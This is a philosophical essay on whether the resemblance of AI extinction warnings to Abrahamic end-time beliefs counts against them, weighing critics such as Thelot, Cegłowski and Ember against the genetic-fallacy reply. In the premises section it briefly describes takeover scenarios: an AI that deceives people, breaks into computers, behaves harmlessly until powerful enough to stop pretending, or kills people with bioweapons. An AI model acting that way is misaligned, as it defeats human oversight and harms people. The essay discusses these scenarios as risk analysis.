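# Does the religious ancestry of AI extinction fears count against them?

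## The extinction argument, religious end-time beliefs and the terms of the dispute

The AI extinction claim is that advanced artificial intelligence has a real chance of killing everyone or permanently ending human control of the future. Some people who work on the technology make this claim. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science, the work of getting AI systems to act as people intend, at the AI company Anthropic. According to Franzen's *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), he put the chance that AI causes human extinction within the next decade at more than 10%. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026 and had earlier worked at its rival OpenAI, said that both companies were "gambling with our lives".

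Critics object to the claim that AI could cause human extinction on many grounds, including its religious ancestry. Judaism, Christianity and Islam have long taught about the end of the world, and these critics think the AI warnings repeat those teachings. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares the warnings with Jewish and Christian texts and finds the same pattern of upheaval followed by paradise. Thelot infers from these similarities that policymakers can give the warnings less weight, and that the warnings are interesting mainly for the old, buried fears behind them.

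The standard reply is that dismissing AI extinction fears because of their religious ancestry commits the genetic fallacy, which is accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of where it came from. Bradley Dowden's textbook entry on LibreTexts, *Genetic Fallacy*, gives the example of a senator who got her plan for new district boundaries from a dream but also has reasons for it. A listener who rejects those reasons on hearing about the dream has paid attention to the wrong thing. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, takes the same line on AI warnings. It opens by setting aside the usual reflections on author and cultural moment, on the ground that the only thing that matters about such a book is whether it is right.

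### The argument in four premises

Writers who make the AI extinction claim differ a good deal in detail, but most of them rely on something like these four premises:

1. People will build AI systems far more capable than people are.
2. Those systems may pursue goals that conflict with human goals.
3. People may be unable to correct or stop them.
4. The result could be human extinction.

A system of the kind in premise 1 is usually called a "superintelligence". Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk by the critic Maciej Cegłowski, lists six assumptions behind the version of the argument that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made famous: thinking minds exist, brains are ordinary matter, the range of possible minds is wide, computers can still get much smaller and faster, an artificial mind would run at the speed of electronics, and it would want to improve itself. All six bear mainly on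 premise 1. The last is supposed to make the change sudden, because each time a system redesigns itself it gets better at doing so, until it reaches some natural limit.

Bostrom's paperclip factory is the standard illustration of premise 2. An AI system whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything within reach into paperclips, including people. It does this without hatred, because its goal takes no account of people.

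On premise 3, Thelot fairly summarizes what Bostrom and others have in mind: a system that manipulates people, breaks into other computers, or behaves harmlessly until it has enough power to stop pretending.

The scenario that people now quote most often for premise 4 comes from *AI 2027*, a forecast that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes its worse ending, in which an AI quietly infects the world's major cities with a dozen biological weapons, triggers them with a chemical spray and sends drones after the survivors. Premise 4 does not require that scenario or any other particular one. The AI extinction claim as a whole does not require premise 4 either, because its definition also covers a future in which people survive but permanently lose control.

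Yudkowsky and Soares state the argument without hedges. Ethics Unwrapped, a University of Texas website, quotes them as saying that everyone will die if any group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques. This is a very strong version of premises 2 to 4. Because the claim is conditional, a person could accept it and still doubt that anyone will ever build such a system.

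### What the Abrahamic religions teach about the end

Eschatology is religious teaching about the end of the world and the final fate of humankind. In the Abrahamic religions, which include Judaism, Christianity and Islam, history happens once, running from creation through a time of trial to an end that God has set. In Jewish thought, the war of Gog and Magog leads to the Messianic Age, when, in Isaiah's image, nations beat their swords into plowshares. In the Christian Book of Revelation, a period of disaster and the rule of a great deceiver, the Antichrist, give way to Christ's return, the Last Judgment and a new heaven and earth. Islamic tradition also has a deceiver, the Dajjal, and a return of Jesus, after which God raises the dead, judges them and admits the saved to paradise. The three religions differ in emphasis, and many believers take much of this figuratively, but all three describe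 a single history that leads through trial and judgement to a renewed world for the saved.

Critics match AI scenarios to this outline stage by stage, but in premise 4 no one is saved. Moynihan emphasizes this difference in *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, arguing that an apocalypse completes the moral order of the universe, whereas extinction ends that order and leaves the physical universe running with no one in it.

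### Resemblance, descent and dependence

Critics who call the fear of AI religious may mean any of three things, which an example helps to separate. Suppose Anna believes the white mushrooms behind her house will kill anyone who eats them. Her grandmother believed the same because she thought a witch had cursed the wood.

Anna's belief resembles her grandmother's, but it may not descend from it, since Anna might have picked it up from a neighbour who never met her grandmother. Even if Anna first heard it at her grandmother's table, her belief need not depend on the witch. If she has since found the mushrooms marked as deadly in a field guide, she would believe it whatever her grandmother had said. If she has never checked, she has no reason for the belief apart from the witch.

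The mushrooms may be deadly in either case. Dependence is bad news about Anna's reasons and no news at all about the mushrooms.

In the case of AI, resemblance means that the fear looks like a religious belief, descent means that it historically came from one, and dependence means that people would not hold it without one. Each needs its own evidence. Comparing the texts can show resemblance. Showing descent requires tracing who read whom and which ideas they took up. To show dependence, a critic would have to give some reason to think that people without the religious background would not be worried by the same facts about AI.

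Critics often infer, without argument, that AI extinction fears depend on religion because they resemble it. Thelot moves from the similarities to policy advice in a single sentence. Cegłowski says of AI alarm, "What it really is is a form of religion," and points to the godlike machine, the urgency and the appeals for money. He adds that the arguments are hard to uproot because they appeal to religious instincts, but he supports this claim about dependence only with a list of resemblances. He also attacks Bostrom's assumptions directly, and the strength of those objections doesn't depend on any comparison between AI and God. Cegłowski's talk is ten years old but still circulates. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) repeated its "Religion 2.0" line in June.

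*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that catalogues the chains of reasoning people offer about AI risk, includes two arguments of this kind. One is that fiction and culture have conditioned the public to fear AI, so the fear is not a rational assessment. This argument asserts that the fear depends on its cultural source. The other is that people who worry about AI make up mechanisms without evidence, which is an error like religious belief, and so their talk resembles a new religion. The resemblance is a conclusion of this second argument and gives it no support. The objection is that the evidence is missing, and a critic could make the same objection to a bad theory in economics.

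Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, points out the resemblance to religious belief but declines to judge whether the *AI 2027* forecasters' predictions are true. Wennerberg describes the future those forecasters prefer as handing control to a "machine God" in the hope of salvation.

### Validity, soundness and degrees of belief

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. "All mushrooms are deadly; this is a mushroom; so this is deadly" is valid but unsound. Neither property depends on who thought of the argument or why. The genetic-fallacy reply rests mainly on this point, which is correct.

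People in this dispute use "valid" more loosely than logicians do. *Memetic Judo #1*, a forum post that answers those who dismiss AI researchers as doomsday prophets, concedes that arguing from past failed predictions is "valid" but weak. The argument is not valid in the logician's sense, because any number of false alarms is compatible with a real one next time. Past false alarms might still be a good reason to doubt the next one.

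The four premises, as they stand, are not a valid argument for the AI extinction claim either, because of the word "may". A tossed coin may land heads and may land tails, but it cannot do both. Likewise, it could be possible that AI systems have dangerous goals, and possible that people cannot stop them, while the only systems beyond anyone's control are friendly. Reading each premise as supposing the ones before it fixes this problem. Premise 3 then becomes: if people build these systems, and the systems have conflicting goals, people may be unable to stop them.

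"May" is still vague, so it helps to put numbers in. A degree of belief is how confident a person is in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). On the repaired reading the degrees of belief multiply:

P(extinction by this route) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

If someone gives premise 1 a probability of 0.8 and each of the other three 0.5, the product is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. This is close to Hubinger's figure, but the inputs are invented and there is no reason to think he reached his figure this way. Lowering premise 3 from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the product to 0.02. According to Pinker, the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, has put the chance of extinction at between one in five and one in three. Yudkowsky and Soares in effect give the last three premises probabilities close to 1.

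Most people who make the AI extinction claim offer a probability rather than a proof, so a critic gains little by showing that the conclusion does not follow with certainty. A critic who thinks religion has inflated the fear should be able to say which of the four numbers it has inflated, because a bias in one need not affect the others.

New information can lower a degree of belief in two ways. Undercutting removes a reason for the belief. Suppose Anna hears her smoke alarm, thinks the kitchen is on fire, and then learns that the alarm goes off at random. Her degree of belief should return to what it was before the alarm rang, though if she can also smell smoke, she still has a reason to worry. Rebutting gives a reason to think the belief is false, as when Anna walks into the kitchen and sees that nothing is burning.

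If the religious ancestry of AI extinction fears counts against them at all, it most naturally does so by undercutting, which means weakening the support for a belief without showing that it is false. If people fear AI because scripture taught their culture to expect an end, then the fact that many people share the fear is weaker evidence of danger, but the ancestry is not evidence that AI is safe. Philosophers use the term "debunking argument" for an argument that a belief lacks support because its causes had nothing to do with whether it is true. A long record of failed doomsday predictions, if it counts, is closer to a rebuttal, because it is a reason to expect that the next prediction will fail too.

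### Four views and three questions

There are roughly four positions on what a religious ancestry can show. On the discounting view, which Thelot and Cegłowski hold, the warnings' likeness to religious prophecy is itself a reason to take them less seriously. On the merits view, ancestry has no bearing on truth, and all one can do with the four premises is examine them. On the debunking view, which lies between these, the causes of a belief are evidence when they would have produced it whether or not it was true, as with Anna if she never opened the field guide. The distortion view comes from Moynihan, who finds real Abrahamic inheritances in the way people talk about superintelligence but also writes that "the risks are very real". He thinks the inheritance distorts how people picture the danger and the alternative to it, above all their hope that a well-behaved superintelligence would bring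 history to a perfect close.

These views differ on three questions. The first is whether the fear of AI extinction depends on the religious tradition. The debunking view requires that it does, and the discounting view usually assumes so. On the merits view the answer hardly matters, because a sound argument stays sound even if someone needed scripture to think of it.

Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 public predictions of the end of the world, most of them tied to the Abrahamic religions. But some failed forecasts of doom were not religious. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) describes how people in the early twentieth century correctly saw that weapons would keep getting more destructive, and concluded that this would eventually destroy civilization. What the record of failed predictions shows about AI warnings depends heavily on whether they belong with the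 religious prophecies, the weapons forecasts or neither.

The last question is how much of the AI argument rests on judgement that culture could shape. An inherited fear can have little influence on a premise that an experiment or a proof can settle. It can have more influence on an estimate like Hubinger's 10%, which is partly a matter of judgement.

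## The case for discounting AI fears because they resemble religious prophecy

Scholars of religion were comparing AI with apocalyptic belief well before the present alarm. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Robert Geraci (2008) studies popular science books, chiefly those of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who hoped that people would one day copy their minds into machines. According to Geraci, early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writers felt alienated from the world, longed for a heavenly new one, and expected purified bodies to live in it. Moravec and Kurzweil match them closely. They resent the limits of the body, look forward to a virtual world of intelligent machines and bodiless people, and expect immortality because people can keep copying a mind once it is software.

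The ancient writers, like Moravec and Kurzweil, describe a break in history that separates the old world from the new. The ancient writers expected God to intervene and end history. In Geraci's account, Moravec and Kurzweil rely instead on evolution to guarantee that the new world arrives.

Geraci does not say that the forecasts are false. Geraci and Robinson (2019) say that engineers who promote uploaded minds "have engaged in religious work", which classifies the activity but leaves open whether anyone will ever upload a mind. In *Futureproofing Humanity*, a book about threats to human survival, Geraci even calls for a "responsible myth" to guide people through them. This suggests that Geraci does not consider being a myth an objection.

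### Thelot's six stages

Other writers argue that the resemblance to religious prophecy is a reason to distrust AI fears. Thelot, who argues this most directly, divides end-of-the-world stories into six stages and gives a religious version and an AI version of each.

| Stage | In religious prophecy | In talk about AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Soiled state | The present world is corrupt and disappointing | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
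| Prophecy | A warning of cataclysm, with a call to prepare | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | Famine, war or collapse, which the worthy survive | People lose jobs and society is upended |
| Existential risk | Humanity's survival is at stake | A superintelligence with the wrong goals ends the human story |
| Intervention | A divine figure saves, judges or defeats evil | A researcher works out how to give the machine the right goals |
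| Utopia | A heavenly kingdom | Abundance, life on other planets, digital immortality |

Thelot also compares the superintelligence to the Antichrist, since both deceive people and appear kind while they gather power. This is probably the best match, because it concerns the danger itself, whereas much of the right-hand column concerns the hopes of people building AI. The AI "prophecy" in the second row, for instance, is a promise, and only the fourth row contains the AI extinction claim.

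The scheme is also loose enough to fit a real emergency. Thelot's examples of the fourth and fifth stages include an approaching asteroid and scientists who discover at the last second how to divert it. An astronomer who had found such an asteroid would fit both stages, and it would be a serious mistake to trust her less for that reason.

Unlike Thelot, Cegłowski explains why a resemblance to religious prophecy should lower anyone's trust in AI fears, in a part of his 2016 talk that (Roughly) Daily reprints. He imagines visitors in funny robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years and that everyone must prepare for the "Great Upbeaming". One can take what he calls the inside view and weigh their arguments, or take the outside view and consider what sort of group they are and how such announcements usually turn out. Cegłowski thinks the choice matters for AI because many believers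 in superintelligence are extremely clever and "can argue you into the ground". Losing an argument to them is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

This policy is sensible for someone who cannot judge the arguments. A person who can't find the flaw in a design for a perpetual motion machine should still not invest in it. But the policy depends on choosing the right comparison group, and much of the persuasive force of Cegłowski's example comes from the robes.

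### An argument from method, record and shared history

The most careful attempt to show that AI warnings belong with religious prophecy is an undergraduate's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. Ember (2022), in *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, is responding to the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at about 10% from AI and about 0.1% from climate change. An existential catastrophe, roughly, is human extinction or an equally permanent loss. The argument goes like this:

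1. Predictions that the world will soon end have, as a class, a terrible record, so distrust is the right starting point.
2. A group earns trust only if it can show that its prediction differs from the others and that the difference makes it more believable.
3. Climate scientists can show this. Evangelical Christians who expect the end soon cannot.
4. AI researchers who predict catastrophe are more like the evangelicals than the climate scientists.
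5. So their warnings deserve less trust than those of climate scientists, and Ord is wrong to rank AI so high.

Most of the essay defends step 4 on three grounds. One is that climate scientists and AI forecasters use different methods. Climate scientists extend a known relationship between greenhouse gases and temperature, and others can check their forecasts. Of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000, all projected warming, and 10 matched the rate scientists later observed. Ember says AI forecasters have no comparable data and predict a sudden break with the past.

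The record of AI research is another ground for discounting AI fears. In 1973 the Lighthill report on British AI research described widespread disappointment among researchers who had entered the field with high hopes. Japan's Fifth Generation Project, launched in 1981 with $850 million from the government, ended in 1992 "with a whimper".

The remaining reason to discount AI fears is their shared history with religious prophecy. Ember thinks the ordinary self-importance of specialists only partly explains why AI researchers keep promising too much, and attributes the rest to the apocalyptic tradition that Geraci describes.

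Ember is 95% sure that AI predictions parallel religious narratives and that this should lower their credibility "at least to some degree", but is unsure by how much. Ember admits to being "extremely distrustful of anything that looks like a religious narrative" and expects readers with a different view of religion to disagree. So how much a reader discounts the predictions depends partly on what they already think of religion. Ember does not conclude that AI is safe, and the essay ends with a worry about automated systems that run more and more of the economy for profit and leave people with less and less control.

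The record of past predictions is the weakest of the three grounds. Lighthill and the Fifth Generation Project show that researchers expected capable AI too soon. Those mistakes bear on premise 1, whether people will build a superintelligence, but not on what it would do. One commenter replied that recent forecasts had often expected advances too late, citing GPT-3 and the 2016 victory of Google's AlphaGo over the Go champion Lee Sedol. Ember accepted that these cases made AI risk somewhat more credible. Progress since 2022 has made the commenter's point much stronger.

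Another commenter pointed out that the greenhouse effect was first proposed in 1824, long before temperatures began to rise, and asked whether the person who proposed it was then closer to a prophet than a scientist. Ember answered by describing how environmental movements grew, which doesn't really address the question. A theory can be good before anyone has data to confirm its main prediction, so critics would have to examine the theory behind the AI warnings to determine whether it is good.

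Comparing AI to climate change is also a problem because, as another commenter observed, most climate scientists do not predict human extinction. Ember uses "apocalyptic" more broadly, to include a nuclear war that killed 99% of people. But Ord's 0.1% estimate is for existential catastrophe, so he could believe everything climate scientists say about heat, floods and fires without changing it.

### Climate campaigners and the anxious smoker

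A commenter who had worked on climate for almost ten years objected that climate campaigning also has strong apocalyptic tendencies. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, among others, had compared parts of the environmental movement to religious sects. The commenter did not mind discounting AI warnings for cultural reasons, but complained that Ember did not apply the same discount to climate warnings.

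Ember replied that the target had been "old religious stories" in secular form rather than gloom in general. The examples were virtual heavens, the colonization of space and a single entity that remakes the world in its image. This answers the objection but considerably weakens Ember's case, because virtual heavens and space colonies play no part in the argument that AI might kill everyone. Only the single all-powerful entity does, and many versions of the argument work without it.

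Another commenter told a story about a smoker who becomes obsessed with dying of lung cancer and quits, then dies in a car crash because he wasn't wearing a seatbelt. His obsession may have been excessive, and he worried about too few dangers, but that doesn't show that smoking ten packs a day is harmless. Ember objected that if nobody had ever died of lung cancer, the man's fear would have been irrational. The commenter agreed that the analogy was imperfect and made a simpler claim, that if there is a plausible reason to think something could happen and would be deadly, it deserves attention whatever its overtones. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Currier, 2025) quotes a similar point about people from the *Guardian*'s review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book: "you can be overconfident, inconsistent, a serial doom-monger, and still be right."

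Ember ended the exchange by agreeing that the religious parallel was meant only as a reason to find the risk less credible, not as proof that it is unreal. The two still disagree about how much less credible the parallel makes it, and neither offers a way to measure this.

### The fear as a source of comfort

Some critics think that the AI story appeals to people because it meets needs that religion used to meet. One of Ember's commenters noticed that many people come to effective altruism from strict religious backgrounds, including evangelical, Mormon and Orthodox Jewish ones, and enter educated circles that offer little shared meaning. A story that ends in either salvation or destruction gives them "relief from uncertainty". The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* argues that people have lived "in relationship" with gods and spirits, as the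 religion scholar Robert Orsi puts it, for about as long as they have done anything, so it is unsurprising that clever people now believe in vengeful gods of the future.

Russell Johnson, who teaches religious studies at the University of Chicago Divinity School, says in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* that some believers find end-time speculation reassuring because it testifies to God's power and they are on God's side. He sees something similar in AI companies, where frightening scenarios confirm that the technology is powerful and worth investing in. He also points out that survival is conditional in both stories. Some people will survive if they are faithful, or if engineers give AI the right values.

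Johnson's account fits people who warn about AI while building it well, since they can imagine themselves on the winning side. It fits Yudkowsky and Soares less well, because they think there is no winning side with current techniques. Needs can also lead people to reject the warnings, since anyone who wants to go on living, or to keep a well-paid job at an AI company, has a motive to find them unconvincing.

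### Andreessen's cult and Becker's religion of salvation

In *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that AI risk "has developed into a cult" in the tradition of millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of society is coming. He copied Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and inserted AI equivalents in brackets. Some are a stretch, such as "AI bans" for the "new, purified world" that follows the disaster. He concluded that the cult's beliefs should not determine laws.

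Andreessen also argues directly that AI is not alive, so it has no goals and cannot want to kill anyone. This is an argument against premise 2, about conflicting goals. The charge of cultishness is separate. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, complained that this charge doesn't answer whether AI will kill everyone. Jacobs sees no plausible scenario in which it does, so he objects only to the reasoning.

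If a religious tone is a reason for distrust, it also counts against Andreessen's own forecasts. He promises every child an AI tutor with "the machine version of infinite love". The Immanent Frame's *Beginning the intelligence age* (2026) likens his manifesto on technology, which repeats "we believe", to a creed.

Adam Becker, a science journalist with a doctorate in astrophysics, avoids this inconsistency by attacking both the hopes and the fears. His book *More Everything Forever* (2025) describes what QOSHE's *The Mad Religion of Technological Salvation* (2025), following Becker, calls "the religion of technological salvation". Reviewing Yudkowsky and Soares in *The Atlantic* that year, he argued that people who predict doom from superintelligence serve the same interests as people who expect it to solve every problem. Even if the warnings do serve those interests, they could still be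 correct.

Becker also objects on other grounds. In a conversation in *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, he and Karpf complain that Yudkowsky and Soares never properly define intelligence. If they are right, premise 1 has a problem. The blogger at dw2 shares Becker's dislike of the technologists' moral certainty but says his book argues against weak versions of the concern about superintelligence.

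### From hopes of paradise to warnings of extinction

Geraci's evidence is mostly about hopes. Moravec and Kurzweil looked forward to the machines, which put them closer to the ancient writers than today's pessimists are. Value the Markets' *AI Apocalypse?* quotes Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature: "In the ancient world, apocalyptic is not negative." Jewish and Christian apocalypses encouraged people in times of hardship by promising them a new world. Moynihan, in a passage reproduced in New Savanna's *The Christian resonance of AI Apocalypse* (2024), notes that people who fear AI "emphatically want to avert" the upheaval they predict.

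Still, some of the evidence transfers, because the same people often hold both the hopes and the fears. Farrell (2025) reports in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that Becker's book opens with Yudkowsky's ambitions for humanity, including "perfect health, immortality". Optimists and pessimists also share premise 1. If a longing for paradise has led people to expect superintelligence too readily, then the pessimists' estimates are too high as well. With the invented numbers from earlier, lowering the probability of premise 1 from 0.8 to 0.4 would cut the chance of extinction from 10% to 5%.

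But a longing for paradise would not inflate people's estimates of the other premises. People who badly want a kind machine god would probably be too quick to believe it will be kind, which would make their estimate of premise 2 too low. Correcting that would push the estimated chance of extinction back up. Geraci's parallels don't show which effect is larger.

### Which of these are claims about resemblance, descent or dependence

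Thelot's stages, Andreessen's brackets and Becker's phrase about a religion of salvation show a resemblance to religion, but Geraci claims descent from it. *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* calls beliefs about uploaded minds "the result of" pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs, though again these are the hopeful beliefs. Cegłowski also claims descent. The synopsis of his talk, reprinted by Boucher, describes programmers importing apocalyptic ideas from religion. Andreessen, besides making the cult comparison, offers a rival ancestry. He traces the fear that technology will destroy its makers to the Greek myth of Prometheus, which is not Abrahamic.

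Ember's objections about method and track record concern evidence and fall under none of the three headings. The point about shared history is a claim of descent, but it comes closer to a claim of dependence when Ember uses that history to explain why researchers keep getting their forecasts wrong.

The claim that AI fear fills a religious need comes closest to dependence, since a person who believes something because it is comforting might well believe it whatever the facts about AI. A critic could test the claim by checking whether people who feel the need strongly judge the same evidence about AI differently from people who don't. Neither Johnson nor Ember's commenter offers such a comparison, and the commenter said the remark was about the story people tell about AI, not the danger.

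## The reply that where an argument comes from has no bearing on its truth

Defenders of the AI extinction claim can accept all of these parallels, including Thelot's six stages and Geraci's history, and still reply that nothing follows about AI. They usually call the critic's mistake the genetic fallacy, a term that is less than a century old and originally had a narrower meaning.

### How philosophers separated origins from reasons

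Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, traces the term "genetic fallacy" to a 1934 logic textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. They used it for two mistakes. The first is assuming that whatever is logically simplest must have come first in time, as when someone works out by reasoning alone how "primitive" people must have invented language or government. The second is supposing that the history of a science or an institution can replace an analysis of its logical structure. Neither is quite the mistake of rejecting a claim because of its origin. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, says that the term's meaning has since widened and that textbooks still disagree about it. On some definitions, accepting a claim because it has a good origin is also an instance of the fallacy.

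The wider meaning owes a lot to the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach. In *Experience and Prediction* (1938), he observed that people's actual thinking is vague, wanders and skips steps that a full logical account would need. A mathematician may find a theorem in one way and present it to the public in quite another. Reichenbach called these the "context of discovery" and the "context of justification", and he assigned epistemology, the study of knowledge, to justification alone (passage quoted in full in Richardson's *Freedom in a Scientific Society*). According to Ward's *The Value of Genetic Fallacies* (2010), the philosopher Wesley Salmon later defined the genetic fallacy as treating matters of discovery as if they were matters of justification. This is roughly what people in the AI dispute mean by it.

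Reichenbach probably had a personal reason for insisting on the distinction. The Nazis condemned scientific theories of "Jewish origin", including his, and he wrote the book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin in 1933. Srinivasan thinks Reichenbach wanted to counter this kind of condemnation, but adds that if he was right about the distinction, his motive has no philosophical interest.

### The same argument from a different author

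It is easy to see what Reichenbach meant by taking a short argument and changing who wrote it:

> All death caps are poisonous, and this mushroom is a death cap.
> So this mushroom is poisonous.

Suppose first that a botanist wrote these lines after a careful examination. The argument is valid because of its form, and its premises are true if death caps contain a poison and the mushroom in the botanist's hand is a death cap.

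Suppose that Anna's grandmother, who believed in the witch, wrote the same lines about the same mushroom. The form hasn't changed, so the argument is still valid. The mushroom hasn't changed either, so the premises are as true as before. If the mushroom is really a harmless look-alike, the argument is unsound whether she or the botanist offers it.

The truth of a few statements does depend on where they come from, because they are about their own origins or authors. For example, "I have never written a sentence" becomes false when anyone writes it down. But the four premises of the AI argument are about AI systems and what people can do about them, so their truth doesn't depend on who wrote them. The product of the premises' probabilities is also the same whether or not the person multiplying them is religious, though a person's religious beliefs may affect which probabilities they choose.

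### A priest's theory of the universe

Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed in 1927 that distant galaxies appear to recede because space itself is expanding. In 1931 he suggested in *Nature* that the universe had begun in an extremely small and dense state. This idea developed into the modern Big Bang theory, and it sounds much like the opening of Genesis. Some scientists who didn't share his faith suspected he had devised it to reconcile physics with religion.

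Luminet (2023) argues in *Big Bang Cosmology and Religious Thought* that they were wrong. As a soldier in the First World War, Lemaître did write an essay that interpreted the first verses of Genesis in this spirit, but he took the Catholic writer Léon Bloy's advice not to mix science with theology. His 1927 paper drew on general relativity and measurements of galaxies, and the universe it described had no beginning. The typescript of the 1931 note ended with a sentence about God, which Lemaître crossed out before publication.

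Lemaître's opponents had philosophical commitments too. Einstein accepted his mathematics in 1927 but told him that the physics was "abominable". Luminet, following the historian Dominique Lambert, attributes this to Einstein's sympathy with Spinoza, who identified God with nature and held that God cannot change. So anyone who wanted to discount ideas with a theological background would have had to discount Einstein's objection along with Lemaître's theory.

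In 1951 Pope Pius XII told the Pontifical Academy of Sciences that science had borne witness to the "Fiat lux", the "let there be light" of Genesis, and concluded, "Therefore, God exists!" This made matters worse for Lemaître, who knew that astronomers had not confirmed his hypothesis and feared they would now think he had invented it to defend the faith. The following year he went to the Vatican and kept his hypothesis out of the pope's next speech to astronomers. His caution was also sensible because, as the Vatican Observatory points out, the 1951 address put the beginning of the universe one to ten billion years ago, and the current estimate is nearly fourteen billion.

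The Soviet Union shows what can happen when people reject a theory because it resembles a religious idea. *The Universe, the Cold War, and Dialectical Materialism* (Kragh, 2012) describes how Andrei Zhdanov, Stalin's chief ideologue, accused Lemaître and others in 1947 of reviving "the fairy tale of the origin of the world from nothing". The next year, a conference of Soviet astronomers and physicists resolved to expose the expanding universe as a theory that promoted "clericalism". From 1934 to 1958, Soviet scientists produced no models of the whole universe like those their Western colleagues discussed.

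Soviet critics also rejected the main rival to the Big Bang, the steady state theory that Fred Hoyle, Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold introduced in 1948. In that theory the universe has no beginning, and many people in the West associated it with atheism. But it required new matter to appear continually out of nothing, which sounded to Soviet critics like divine creation. A test that rules out both leading theories because they sound religious is not much help in choosing between them.

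Some Soviet objections were much better. The astrophysicist Victor Ambartsumian objected that the models of the universe assumed matter was spread evenly, and that astronomers had too little data to justify this. His objection would have been just as good if a religious believer had made it.

Observation eventually settled the question. In 1965 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, two American radio astronomers, reported faint microwave radiation coming from every part of the sky. Physicists working on the Big Bang had predicted such a remnant of a hot early universe, and the steady state theory had no good explanation for it. Kragh dates the theory's general abandonment to about the same year. By then Yakov Zeldovich, who had helped build the Soviet nuclear bomb, was leading Soviet research on a universe that began in a very dense state.

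Defenders of AI warnings should be a little careful with this example, though. The theory closely resembles Genesis, but if Luminet is right, it did not come from Genesis. The example therefore shows that resemblance does not prove descent. Geology better shows what happens when a scientific claim does come from scripture.

### Noah's flood

Early geologists often started from the Bible. In 1695 the English naturalist John Woodward argued that Noah's flood had dissolved the Earth's rocks and that the material had then settled in layers, with the heaviest at the bottom. Anyone could check this against the side of a quarry, where the layers are not in that order.

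William Buckland, a clergyman who taught geology at Oxford, had a more careful version. In 1823 he attributed the loose gravel and clay over much of northern Europe to a single recent flood. He also cited a Yorkshire cave where mud covered the bones of hyenas and other animals. He thought the hyenas had lived there and the flood had left the mud.

Other geologists then looked more closely at the gravels and found that they had formed at different times, so no single flood could have left them all. Adam Sedgwick, also a clergyman, had supported the flood theory but publicly withdrew his support in 1831 as president of the Geological Society of London. Buckland changed his mind too, and later accepted Louis Agassiz's view that glaciers had left much of the material.

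In this case the theory did have religious ancestry, and it was false. But that ancestry was as plain in 1823 as in 1831, and Sedgwick changed his mind because of evidence from the gravel.

### Smoking research in Nazi Germany

Even a claim with a much more disreputable ancestry than Genesis can be true. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gives the example of smoking in *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021), an essay for the American Philosophical Association's blog. German scientists in the Nazi period were among the first to find that smoking causes cancer. In 1939, Franz Müller compared lung cancer patients with healthy men and found many more heavy smokers among the patients. Hitler, who hated smoking, gave his own money to an institute that studied the dangers of tobacco. When Western countries later considered smoking bans, the tobacco industry was quick to bring up the Nazis.

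Boudry answers that the independent evidence is overwhelming, and that people would have discovered the danger even if the Nazi party had never existed. Researchers in Britain and the United States published large studies in 1950 that found the same link. In the terms used earlier, the belief that smoking causes cancer partly descends from Nazi research but does not depend on it.

I don't think it follows that a doctor who read the German studies in 1943 should have ignored where they came from. The regime wanted a particular result, which was a good reason to repeat the work before trusting it, but not to conclude that cigarettes were safe.

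Evidence decided all of these cases, and nobody could have predicted the outcomes from the ancestry alone. However, there are only a handful of them, and philosophers and historians like to tell them because they are striking. The cases show that a claim with a suspicious ancestry can be true, but finding out how often such claims are true would require counting cases that nobody had picked to make a point.

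### Which premise is false?

Suppose a historian found letters proving that every prominent writer on AI extinction took the idea from the Book of Revelation. This would establish the idea's religious ancestry far more firmly than anyone has so far, but the historian would still have to say which of the four premises is false or improbable. The letters would have no bearing on whether people will build systems more capable than themselves, or on whether those systems will have goals that conflict with ours.

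Some critics dispute a premise of the AI argument, as Andreessen does when he denies that AI has goals. His objection may be good or bad, but it bears on whether the argument is sound. Thelot's six stages do not, because the AI story could fit all six perfectly even if every premise were true. The same rule applies to reassuring arguments about AI. An engineer who proved that operators could always shut such a system down would have refuted premise 3, even if she got the idea from the legend of the golem.

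C. S. Lewis, the Christian writer and literary scholar, used the name "Bulverism" for assuming that an opponent is wrong and explaining how he became so silly, without first refuting him. His 1940s essay "Bulverism" describes an invented character, Ezekiel Bulver, who as a small boy hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother tells his father that he says so only because he is a man, and the boy concludes that refutation is unnecessary.

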